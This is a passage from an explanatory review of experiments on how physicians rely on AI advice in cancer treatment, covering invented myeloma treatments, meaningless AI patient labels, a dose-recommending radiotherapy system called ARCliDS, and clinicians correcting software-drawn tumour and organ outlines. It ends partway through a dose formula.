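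There is a more charitable explanation. Some interviewees regarded red as the more aggressive treatment. If doubts about the evidence make a physician more cautious with a frail patient, they would push her towards blue, which nearly everyone had already chosen for K. Patients J and L fit this account. The model's predictions had drawn physicians towards red, and on learning about the training data six of the 32 moved back to blue for J and nine for L. (With so few participants, neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.)

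Caution cannot explain most of the shift away from red for K, though. Patient I was equally frail, also had kidney disease and was just as far from the training data, but 24 physicians chose red for him at the end, compared with three for K. The two men differed in chromosomal risk, but this had hardly affected choices once physicians had seen the trial data (27 and 25 chose red). The main difference was that the model predicted a benefit from red for I and none for K.

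Even so, K has no reference answer, and blue may have been the better choice. The trial did not apply to him either, and a physician who preferred a model with no data on kidney disease to a trial with no data on frailty made no obvious mistake. The text that disclosed the gap in the training data also reported the model's high scores on outside patients, and one resident reasoned that "Even though the training dataset wasn't representative, it still performed well". The text did not specify whether those patients included men like K, so physicians could not tell whether the scores applied to him. K still shows that most physicians kept following the model after losing a good reason to do so, which is stronger evidence of overreliance than C or D, where they had no such warning.

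Inattention may have contributed. Six of the physicians later worked through K again in an interview, thinking aloud. All six chose blue after seeing the predictions, and four returned to red when they read about the training data, compared with three out of 32 in the main study. Six volunteers are too few for a reliable rate, and the interviewers' questions directed attention to the model. But the difference is so large that some physicians in the main study may have read the disclosure without considering what it meant for their choice.

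### Validation that physicians could not describe

For patients C, E and I, the team added a fourth step, in which the physicians read that the developers had used the model to imitate the trial with records of patients who resembled its participants. This check is more relevant than a ranking score because it tests whether the model recovers a known treatment effect. For C, the imitation matched the trial. For E and I, the physicians responded to two versions, one with a match and one without.

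Their ratings moved in the expected direction. For E, the average reliability rating rose from 6.8 to 7.3 when the imitation succeeded and fell to 5.1 when it failed. Treatment choices barely changed, as 27 physicians chose red before the fourth step, 27 after a success and 26 after a failure. They had little reason to switch because the trial and the model both favoured red for this patient. The team never showed physicians a failed imitation for a patient where the trial and the model disagreed, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped them from following the model against the trial.

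At the end, the questionnaire asked the physicians to explain in their own words what the imitation had done. Twenty of the 32 could not, even with a screenshot as a reminder. They had nevertheless rated its influence on their decisions at 5.7 out of 10 on average. Many seem to have noticed whether the result favored the model without understanding the test. They coped better with the plainer statement about training data, since their reliability ratings fell for all four patients the data did not cover.

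### Patients who contradict the AI's label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, invented a disease, a drug and the odds of recovery so that their task would have a right answer. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who worked as doctors. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 participants and the second had 118. General medicine was the most common specialty in both.

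Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the odds of recovery were the same in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients as the correct answer.

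| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians favoured the "highly sensitive" patients and believed that the drug worked better for them. When the drug worked, the false label harmed the "low sensitivity" patients. On average, about 13 of the 30 went untreated, so roughly seven fewer recovered than if everyone had received the drug. Among the "highly sensitive" patients, the loss was fewer than two recoveries.

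Treating according to the label also affected what physicians could learn. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three to show what happened without the drug. The average judgement for that group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have been reporting how often treated patients recovered instead of how much the drug improved the chance of recovery. In the "low sensitivity" group, a typical physician had about 13 untreated patients to compare with 17 treated ones, and the average judgement of 51 was almost exactly right.

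Lack of comparison cannot explain the results of the second experiment, because physicians had both treated and untreated patients to compare. For the "low sensitivity" group, the average physician treated 11 patients, of whom about eight recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. The recovery rates were similar, so the drug appeared useless, yet physicians rated its effectiveness at 47. Those who gave more doses tended to rate it higher, but this correlation does not establish that giving doses raised the rating.

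An earlier version of the task also suggests that the label affects judgement directly. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) used lay participants and did not attribute the classification to AI. Participants with a plentiful supply of an effective drug treated both groups of patients about equally, so they saw similar evidence for each, but they still judged the drug more effective for patients with the favourable label.

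Physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how they used the labels. The 2026 team expected physicians who liked AI in general, or who thought this AI reliable, to favour the "highly sensitive" patients more strongly. In the first experiment only, they measured general attitudes with a 20-item questionnaire and perceived reliability with a single question. Neither had a significant effect on the doses given. A sample of 105 could easily miss a modest effect, but the result agrees with the myeloma experiment and with Skitka's flight simulator study, where participants' opinions of an aid also did not reliably predict how much they relied on it.

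Vinas and colleagues also defend the physicians. The physicians did not know the disease or the drug, the instructions never described the AI as experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so it may be sensible to treat according to the label, at least at first. This defence is less convincing for the effectiveness judgements, which the physicians made after seeing 60 outcomes and which did not commit them to any action.

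The experiments also had no group of physicians who received the same labels from another source, so they cannot show that AI was the cause. The lay participants' results suggest that a classification from any source can have this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a diagnostic experiment that made this comparison. In that experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

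### The comparison with diagnosis

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in cancer care concerns diagnosis. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Dratsch called the effect on experienced radiologists surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the study's publisher, RSNA.

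These falls probably overstate the harm, because the higher figures come from mammograms with a correct suggestion, which may itself have improved accuracy, rather than from the same radiologists working unaided. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes more directly compared ten breast-screening readers' performance with and without AI. The readers detected a median of 71% of a set of cancers when they worked alone, but 39% when they had help from an AI that had missed them.

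Later experiments found smaller or less uniform effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

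In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not directly comparable with Dratsch's, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Correct advice corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 assessments, so when judgements are scored only as right or wrong, the experts lost slightly more correct judgements than they gained.

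Experience seems to give some protection in these reading tasks, though the amount varies. That protection may not extend to treatment, where a specialist has no scan to recheck. The myeloma experiment included only three attendings, too few to test this.

### What simulated cases can and cannot show

The most informative comparisons in these studies required a simulation, because clinics do not have pairs of patients who differ only in kidney disease, and physicians cannot be certain that a real drug has no effect. By controlling these details, the researchers could show that a model's prediction or an AI's label changed physicians' choices, and could separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of information about the model's training.

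However, the rates at which physicians followed the AI depend on choices the researchers made. Hussain and colleagues decided how often the model would contradict the trial, and Vinas and colleagues used an AI whose labels were never informative. A physician who followed 72% of such predictions in an experiment might follow far more or far fewer from her own hospital's software, whose record and reputation she knew.

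Because the treatments were fictitious, the physicians also lacked much of what clinicians normally use to question a model. An oncologist who has given a real drug to many high-risk patients may notice an implausible prediction, but nobody has experience with treatment red. The physicians could not consult a guideline or a tumour board, or ask the patient whether he would accept more side effects for a longer remission. They therefore probably relied on the AI more than they would in practice.

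Other features of the simulations could have had the opposite effect. The participants had no other patients waiting, and the myeloma physicians were given facts about the model that they might have had to search for in a hospital. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the frequency of harmful switches stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger. Real consequences might also make clinicians more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a system that their hospital has approved. The experiments cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

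The participants were also not typical of the clinicians who choose cancer treatments. Nearly nine in ten physicians invited to the myeloma study did not take part, and those who did were young and mostly in training. Vinas and colleagues relied on Prolific users who said they were doctors, few of whom are likely to treat cancer. Because the red and blue treatments have no true effects, the myeloma experiment cannot show whether any patient would have lived longer had the physician ignored the model.

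## Radiation oncologists working with a dose-recommending model

The physicians in those experiments chose between invented treatments, and few of them specialised in cancer. A study at two US cancer centres, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), was closer to clinical practice. Radiation oncologists and residents set doses for real past patients, first alone and then with advice from a working AI system called ARCliDS.

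### Changing the dose partway through

Clinicians usually keep the dose per fraction fixed throughout a course of radiotherapy. In response-adaptive radiotherapy, they deliver part of the course, measure how the tumour and healthy tissue have responded, and set the dose for the remaining fractions. Few hospitals do this outside trials yet.

The standard lung treatment in the study was 30 fractions of 2 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation). After 20 fractions, the clinician could choose a dose from 1.5 to 4 Gy for each of the last ten. The standard liver treatment was five fractions of 10 Gy. After three fractions and a month's break, the clinician chose a dose from 1 to 15 Gy for each of the last two.

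### How ARCliDS reaches a recommendation

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making*, describe ARCliDS, which works in six steps.

1. **Describe the patient.** The developers narrowed 297 measurements of lung patients, and 110 of liver patients, to 13 for each disease. The lung set includes blood proteins, scan features, gene variants and the radiation absorbed so far. The features form a graph in which lines join related features. A neural network passes information only along these lines, so it has fewer connections to learn.
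2. **Project the dose.** For each possible dose per fraction, a radiobiological formula estimates how much radiation the tumour and the healthy organ will have absorbed by the end.
3. **Predict the outcome.** The system converts each absorbed dose *g* into a tumour control probability (TCP) or a normal tissue complication probability (NTCP), using an S-shaped curve: p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − g)/T)). One network sets μ, the dose at which the probability reaches 50%, and another sets T, which determines how gradually the curve rises.
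4. **Score the outcome.** Each dose earns TCP × (1 − NTCP). It earns one extra point if TCP is above 50% and NTCP below 50%, or two if it meets a stricter target (for lung, above 70% and below 17.2%).
5. **Learn to choose.** The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Because nobody could try out doses on real patients, the developers generated 10,000 synthetic ones. A decision network learned from the rewards that each dose would earn for them, and it recommends the dose with the highest expected reward.
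6. **Show the uncertainty.** Five versions of the system each make a prediction. The clinician sees the average, with error bars showing how far the five differ.

The clinician also sees a chart of TCP against NTCP across the whole range of doses, with the recommended dose marked.

The error bars leave out an important source of uncertainty. All five versions of the model learned outcomes from the same 67 lung patients or 71 liver patients, so the error bars can be narrow even when all five versions are wrong. When the developers tested the system on patients held back from training, it scored 0.73 for ranking lung patients by tumour control and 0.79 for ranking them by lung inflammation, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For liver patients, it scored 0.74 for tumour control and 0.68 for toxicity. The liver control score varied widely with the choice of test patients (standard deviation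 0.27), so the average is a poor guide to how the system would perform on new patients.

Nobody knew the best dose for any patient, so the developers checked only whether the model was right to recommend a higher or lower dose. They counted a higher dose as good advice if the tumour had returned and the patient had not been injured, and a lower dose as good advice if the patient had been injured. Among patients with poor outcomes, 74% of the lung recommendations met these criteria, but only 30% of the liver recommendations did.

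### What the evaluators did

Thirteen clinicians completed the study. Nine assessed the same eight lung patients and eight assessed the same nine liver patients, including four who did both. The clinicians ranged from residents to a physician with 21 years' experience, but only one in each group specialized in the organ being treated.

For each patient, the evaluators studied the scans, treatment plan and clinical details, then entered a dose and rated their confidence. Next, they saw ARCliDS's advice, entered a dose again and answered four questions about their trust in it. They could not go back, and the second screen did not display their first dose.

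| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decisions | 72 | 72 |
| Changed after the advice | 41 (57%) | 34 (47%) |
| Dose raised | 31 | 9 |
| Dose lowered | 10 | 25 |
| Correlation of trust with agreement | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between evaluators, before | 0.102 | 0.117 |
| Agreement between evaluators, after | 0.201 | 0.195 |

The advice probably caused many of these changes, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its doses without advice. The further an evaluator's first dose was from the recommendation, the further they tended to move towards it (correlations of 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver). Some of that correlation would appear even if the advice had no effect, because someone who first enters an unusually low dose is likely to enter a higher one on a second try.

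The link between trust and agreement also comes partly from how the two were measured. Agreement was measured by how close the final dose was to the recommended one. The trust score ran from 0 to 5, and two of those points came from agreeing with the recommended dose range, so an evaluator who accepted the dose scored higher on trust almost by definition.

Agreement between evaluators roughly doubled after the advice, but it started very low. The figures in the table estimate how much of the variation in doses came from differences between patients. Before the advice, that share was only about a tenth, and the rest came from differences between evaluators and from chance. The estimates are imprecise, and their ranges before and after the advice overlap widely. Evaluators who all move towards the same number will agree more even if the number is wrong, so greater agreement is not necessarily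 an improvement.

The evaluators seem to have had doubts about the changes they made most often. They mostly raised the dose in the lung cases and lowered it in the liver cases, and in both, changes in that direction tended to go with a loss of confidence, though the correlations were weak (−0.24 for lung and 0.28 for liver). Confidence was generally higher for doses near the standard ones.

### Two evaluators who kept every lung dose

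Two evaluators changed none of their lung doses. The supplement to *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, the study's 2024 preprint by Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, gives their backgrounds and some of their comments.

Evaluator 7 was a resident with three years' experience. For one patient, ARCliDS recommended 3 Gy per fraction, but the resident stayed at 2 Gy, explaining that several high-quality trials had shown "no benefit of dose escalation". In the preprint, Niraula and colleagues label this comment "confirmation bias".

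That label seems unfair. Most physicians in the myeloma experiment abandoned a trial result when a model's output conflicted with it, whereas this resident preferred randomised trials to a model trained on 67 patients. An earlier version of ARCliDS had made physically implausible predictions, so its developers constrained its curves so that they could only rise with dose. The model could therefore never predict that extra radiation would fail to improve tumour control. It also did not predict survival, which a trial of higher doses might well measure. Still, the trials do not settle the matter, because a higher dose could help selected patients without helping the average one.

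The resident was not opposed to the system in general. For a liver patient, the resident lowered the dose from 7 to 4 Gy, close to the recommended 4.2 Gy, after noticing that predicted tumour control was nearly identical at every dose.

Evaluator 8, a prostate cancer specialist with 21 years' experience, gave ARCliDS the full five points for trust on all eight lung patients and made no changes. Niraula and colleagues describe this specialist and another evaluator as clinicians who do not believe in the system, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect trust score. The specialist may already have chosen doses close to the recommended ones. Alternatively, the specialist may have answered without paying attention, since ticking the first option on every trust question gave a score of five.

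### Following the curves instead of the advice

Some evaluators rejected the recommended dose but relied on the AI's predictions, which were charted beside it. For one liver patient, the liver specialist first chose 10 Gy, and ARCliDS recommended 9.6 Gy. The specialist then cut the dose to 3 Gy because the chart showed a large rise in toxicity for a small gain in tumor control, and their confidence fell from 5 to 2. They wrote that they were "surprised the AI wants to go so high". The study's measure of agreement makes this look like a firm rejection of the AI, even though its predictions prompted the cut.

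The specialist did something similar for a patient whose tumour was by far the largest of the nine, at 469 cubic centimetres. The first dose was 8 Gy and the recommendation was 7.8 Gy, but the final dose was 5 Gy.

In a lung case, a resident raised the dose per fraction from 2 to 4 Gy, the highest the study allowed, although ARCliDS recommended 2.9 Gy. The resident had noticed that the gap between TCP and NTCP kept widening as the dose rose. Another resident doubted the chart for the same patient, commenting that a 4% increase in NTCP for an extra 10 Gy seemed low, "especially with such small error bars".

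Niraula and colleagues regard bypassing the recommendation to reduce toxicity as desirable, because relying too much on it could lead to errors. But bypassing it protects patients only if the curves are more reliable than the recommendation, and the liver cases gave good reason to doubt the curves.

### Curves built on very few failures

Treatment controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the data that Niraula and colleagues cite. The 2023 paper reports only one failure among the patients who had adaptive treatment. With so few failures, the model could not learn how much radiation a tumour needs. It predicted a high chance of control for most patients, and the prediction barely changed across the full range of doses.

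Predicted toxicity did change with dose, so reducing the dose appeared to make treatment safer with almost no loss of benefit. This probably explains much of the shift towards lower liver doses, including the resident's move from 7 to 4 Gy. The toxicity curve was also uncertain, because only seven patients in the adaptive group had shown toxicity. Niraula and colleagues tried standard corrections for unbalanced data when they built the system, but found them inadequate.

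The evaluators who lowered the dose may have been right. This kind of radiotherapy controls most liver tumours, and one evaluator argued that the full standard dose was unnecessary. But a flat curve can mean either that a lower dose works just as well or that the data contain too few failures to show the difference, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

The NTCP for lung patients covered only lung inflammation, but the evaluators commented mostly on the oesophagus. The lung specialist repeatedly warned that a higher dose would injure the oesophagus. One resident asked which organs the NTCP covered and whether the training patients had received durvalumab, an immunotherapy drug whose adoption had raised the risk of lung inflammation. They had not, because the lung data came from a trial whose results were published in 2017, before durvalumab became standard. A clinician who knew this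 would have good reason to treat the predicted risk as too low.

### Scoring the changed doses

Niraula and colleagues had no reference answer, so they scored the evaluators' doses with TCP × (1 − NTCP), a measure of tumor control without complication. ARCliDS uses the same measure for its basic reward.

In the lung case where evaluator 7 cited the trials, for example, ARCliDS recommended 3 Gy, with a TCP of 0.669 and an NTCP of 0.634. A different resident chose 2.2 Gy after reading the chart as showing a TCP of 65% and an NTCP of 61%.

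- Recommended dose: 0.669 × (1 − 0.634) = 0.245
- Resident's dose: 0.65 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.254

The resident's dose scores slightly higher on the system's formula, and neither dose qualifies for a bonus. ARCliDS can recommend a lower-scoring dose because its recommendations come from a separate network that has only learned to approximate the rewards. Several evaluators noticed such mismatches between the chart and the advice.

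Across all the changed decisions, the average score rose by 0.0011 for lung patients and 0.0059 for liver patients. Taken at face value, that is about one more good outcome per 1,000 lung patients and six more per 1,000 liver patients. The median change for lung patients was slightly negative (−0.0011). Niraula and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as an improvement, but it is very small, and the model being tested supplied both probabilities used in the score.

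This circularity matters most for the liver patients. Suppose a model gives a TCP of 0.93 and an NTCP of 0.40 at one dose, and 0.92 and 0.30 at a lower one (invented numbers). The score rises from 0.56 to 0.64, so the lower dose looks better. If the true TCP at the lower dose is only 0.75, the score falls to 0.53, but clinicians cannot detect this loss using a model trained on data with hardly any failures.

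### Whether anyone relied on it too much

Niraula and colleagues report that they "didn't find any evidence of overreliance". Their results count against wholesale deference. Evaluators left about half of their original doses unchanged, some moved away from the recommended dose, and their comments raised specific and often well-founded objections. However, there were only 48 comments, and a handful of evaluators wrote most of them.

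The study could not have detected subtler overreliance, because it had no reference answers to show when the advice was wrong. Niraula and colleagues also drew the patients from the model's original dataset, so its predictions were probably better than they would be for new patients. They acknowledge this, and point out that the evaluators had never seen these patients and did not know their outcomes. That is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of whether AI influences doses, but it does not help establish whether the influence was excessive.

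The evaluators may not have been independent of the project either. The preprint lists 13 co-authors who took part in the study and evaluated the software, the same number as there were evaluators. One of the 13 is also an inventor on the ARCliDS patent application. People involved in the project might judge the system more favorably than outsiders would, or spot its faults more quickly.

Niraula and colleagues suggest that a future study could give clinicians deliberately faulty advice. Researchers wouldn't need to know the best dose for each patient. They could, for example, alter a recommendation so that it clearly exceeded the safe limit for the oesophagus, then count how many clinicians accepted it.

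## Correcting tumour and organ outlines drawn by software

Researchers can test clinicians with a known error more easily in an outline than in a dose, because they can sometimes establish where part of the outline should run. They then show clinicians a software outline that runs elsewhere and measure how far the clinicians move it towards the correct position. A bladder cancer study did this in 2026. A prostate cancer study compared outlines that oncologists drew by hand with software outlines that they had edited.

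### Automatic contouring and the duty to review

A clinician outlining an organ by hand traces its edge on up to a hundred slices of a CT scan (*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*). Most newer outlining programs use deep learning. Developers train a neural network on scans that clinicians have outlined, and the network then labels each small block of a new scan as inside or outside a structure. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds said they used such software routinely. About 41% estimated that it saved 11–20 minutes per case.

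NICE requires a professional to review the contours, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes whoever approves them responsible for their use. The reviewer should check every slice from three directions, starting with the targets and the organs close to them. The guidance warns that automatic outlines usually have smooth edges and a plausible shape, which can hide errors. Besides automation bias, it warns of *anchoring*, in which the first outline a reviewer sees has too much influence on her judgement.

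Reviewers can miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, researchers planted errors in cases that physicists had to approve. The first physicist caught half of them. A software fault then forced the team to restart with fewer cases and only one planted error, a set of missing scan slices, which none of the physicists noticed. Only four physicists took part, so the test shows little about how often reviewers miss errors.

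### Measuring the difference between two outlines

The most common measure is the *Dice coefficient*, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). For two volumes A and B, it is:

2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

Suppose the correct target has a volume of 100 cm³, the software's version is 90 cm³, and the two overlap by 85 cm³. The Dice coefficient is then (2 × 85)/(100 + 90), or 0.89.

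The Dice coefficient depends heavily on the size of the structure. If software omits 5 cm³ of a 200 cm³ bladder, the coefficient is 0.99, but if it omits 5 cm³ of a 10 cm³ structure, the coefficient is 0.67. Researchers therefore also measure the distance between the two surfaces. The *mean distance to agreement* is the average gap over the surface, while the *95% Hausdorff distance* is the distance within which 95% of the gaps fall. If two outlines are 1 mm apart over nine-tenths of the surface and 11 mm apart over the rest, the mean distance is 2 mm and the 95% Hausdorff distance is 11 mm.

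Neither kind of measure reliably predicts whether a clinician would accept an outline. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) asked four reviewers to judge a program's outlines for 69 patients. An outline failed if at least two reviewers thought it had missed the organ or needed complete redrawing. Although every heart outline had a Dice coefficient above 0.8, 11% failed. No prostate outline failed, even though only 41% were above 0.8. The program also did worse with unusual patients, failing on the aorta in 60% of chest cases with a pacemaker or a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of typical chest cases.

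### Thirteen physicians and three starting outlines

The bladder changes shape from day to day, so in online adaptive radiotherapy clinicians update the target at each treatment session. Software carries the existing outline over to a new scan, a physician corrects it, and the machine delivers a plan made for that day's anatomy.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians correct software-drawn outlines on scans from ten treatment sessions. Each physician saw two scans side by side. The first showed the reference clinical target volume (CTV), and the second, taken later in the same session, showed the CTV outline that software had carried over from the first. The physician had to adjust the second outline to fit the same anatomy as the first.

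The team produced the second outline in three ways. One program stretched the CTV to follow the bladder and rectum, which AI had outlined. Another also matched the brightness of the two images. The third method copied the CTV across unchanged. Every physician corrected all three versions of each case, in random order over three sittings, without knowing which method had produced each one.

The team scored 13 short segments of the outline near landmarks such as the pubic bone. They established where each segment belonged by lining up the two scans at the landmark rather than asking a panel of experts.

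The 13 physicians and 13 segments gave 169 comparisons between the two programs. In 151 of them (89%), the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. This percentage doesn't measure how much error the physicians removed, because it could be just as high if they had removed nine-tenths of every error. On average, they removed only about 30% of the error. The best physician removed about 57%, and at least one removed essentially none. (The abstract of *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* gives a different range, 16% to 50%.) Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience removed 12 to 13 percentage points more than those with less.

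The physicians did make larger changes to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they often seem to have noticed a problem but not moved the line far enough. Merging all their corrections into one consensus outline still left about 62% of the original error. Merging cancels out individual mistakes, but not errors that everyone makes in the same direction.

### Anchoring or a difficult task

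Even when the same physician corrected the same segment on the same scan, the final outline depended on the starting one, so task difficulty alone cannot explain these results. But difficulty may explain why the physicians relied on the starting outline so heavily. The edge of a CTV is often invisible on the scan, which gives a physician some reason to leave the outline unchanged.

Partial correction can be the best approach. Suppose a physician's own reading of the scan is typically off by 3 mm, the software's is off by 2 mm, and their errors are unrelated. To be as accurate as possible on average, she should give her own reading a weight of 2²/(2² + 3²), or 31%. She would then correct about 31% of the software's error, much as the real physicians did.

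Guberina and colleagues chose cases in which that policy would perform poorly. They screened 213 treatment sessions for places where the two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm, so at least one program had to be substantially wrong. The study therefore measures how physicians handle large errors, not how often they occur. A physician who trusted the software because its past outlines were usually close would look too trusting here, even if her trust was right on average.

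Her trust would still lack resolution. If a program is usually accurate but occasionally fails outright, a large gap between its outline and her own reading is a sign of failure, and she should correct most of it. The physicians did not seem to treat large gaps differently from small ones. In the segments with large disagreements, 70% of the error remained after correction. Over the rest of the surface, where the two programs typically differed by only 1.8 mm, about 75% of the difference remained. Leaving most of a 7 mm discrepancy may be harmful, though leaving a 2 mm one usually isn't.

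Difficulty is also unlikely to fully explain the errors, because physicians could have found the correct position using the reference outline on the neighbouring screen and a nearby landmark, such as a bone. The study had no group of physicians who drew the target without a starting outline, so it shows that the outline influenced physicians but not whether they would have done better without it. If such a group had come within 2 mm of the correct position, the software would clearly have made the others worse, but if they had been 6 mm off, even a poor starting outline might have helped.

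The influence was not specific to AI either, since one of the three methods was a plain copy and the physicians did not know which method's outline they were correcting.

The disagreement the team used to select its cases could also warn of errors. In *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system*, Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues found that a discrepancy between two independently generated contours strongly indicates an error in one of them. Their method detected errors with over 90% accuracy for most structures in the female pelvis. It would not catch a mistake that both programs made. Other safeguards include maps of the model's uncertainty, as tested in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), and hospital records of how often staff edit the outlines.

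### Agreement without accuracy

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) did include outlines drawn from scratch. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they edited a commercial AI program's outlines for the same patients. A panel of a radiologist and two prostate radiation oncologists then agreed on a reference outline. The table gives average Dice coefficients.

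| | Prostate (CTV) | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Agreement between the two oncologists** | | | |
| Drawing by hand | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Editing the AI outline | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| **Agreement with the panel** | | | |
| AI outline, unedited | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| First oncologist, editing | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
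| Second oncologist, editing | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

With the AI, the two oncologists agreed much more closely with each other on the prostate, but both moved further from the panel. Their edited outlines fall between the AI's and their hand-drawn ones, as one would expect of clinicians who follow a weaker tool without telling its good advice from its bad. By the distance measure, the second oncologist's edited prostate outlines were even further from the panel's than the AI's were (11.8 mm compared with 9.7 mm). The AI did not similarly worsen their outlines of the bladder, which has a clearer edge and which the AI had outlined well.

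Agreement between oncologists can rise while their accuracy falls. Suppose the true edge of the prostate is at 0 mm on a ruler, and two oncologists working alone would put it at −3 mm and +3 mm. The software puts it at +6 mm, and each oncologist moves the software's line 30% of the way towards her own choice. The oncologists' lines end up at +3.3 mm and +5.1 mm. The distance between them has shrunk from 6 mm to 1.8 mm, but their average error has grown from 3 mm to 4.2 mm.

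Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that automation bias may explain the results for the prostate and rectum, or that the oncologists may have noticed the deviations and judged the outline good enough. That judgement could be reasonable, because the Royal College of Radiologists advises editing only where a change would affect the treatment plan. The researchers did not record contouring times or interview the oncologists, so they can't tell whether the oncologists accepted the deviations or missed them. The study also had only two participants, who always drew by hand first. The reference has limits too, since panel members may share habits with colleagues who draw by hand.

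Other studies mostly measure how closely clinicians agree with one another. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. Nearly all found that different clinicians' contours overlapped more when edited from automatic ones than when drawn manually. The gains were most consistent for structures with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, and some studies found little benefit for lymph node regions in the breast and pelvis. Darby and colleagues caution that clinicians who agree more may share a systematic error. Only one of the 25 studies, by Arjmandi and colleagues, explicitly assessed automation bias.

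Some gains in agreement in the review are so large that clinicians may have simply accepted the software's outlines. In a study of seven centres, the Dice coefficient for the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves running from the neck to the arm, rose from 0.33 by hand to 0.88 or 0.89 with software. Clinicians whose hand-drawn outlines differed so much probably did not all find the nerves independently once the software had drawn a line. The software's version could still have been better than their own.

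Consistent outlines have some value even if they are no more accurate. Researchers derive dose limits for an organ from a particular definition of its borders, so a limit means little if each clinician draws the organ differently. A hospital that knows its software always draws the rectum too short can also teach reviewers to look for that error.

When the software is good enough, editing its outlines can improve accuracy as well. *BAT-RM* (2026) presents a program for cervical cancer that its developers tested with clinicians at several centres. They measured overlap as the shared volume divided by the combined volume, which is stricter than Dice. The program alone scored 0.947. With its help, junior clinicians improved from 0.899 to 0.965, and their average time fell from 152 to 29 minutes. Experts, who were already better than the program, improved slightly, from 0.980 to 0.986. The experts'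 result is puzzling because they edited an average of only 0.4 slices per case, which seems too few to raise the program's outlines from 0.947 to 0.986. The juniors' gain is easier to believe because the program was better than they were.

AI also helped physicians outline healthy organs in a larger trial. According to *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), 37 physicians at five centres used AI to outline organs at risk in 500 patients with chest tumours, and achieved better geometric agreement in much less time than by hand. The same paper notes that boundary errors remain larger for targets than for organs.

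### From a contour error to the dose

A contour error harms the patient only if it changes the dose to the tumour or a healthy organ. If the outline leaves out part of the target, that part may receive too little radiation. The average dose hides this, because a few surviving cancer cells can regrow the tumour. Physicists therefore use the *generalised equivalent uniform dose* (gEUD), the even dose that would have the same biological effect as the uneven one. *On the gEUD biological optimization objective for organs at risk* defines it as:

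gEUD = (Σ vᵢDᵢᵃ)^(1/a)

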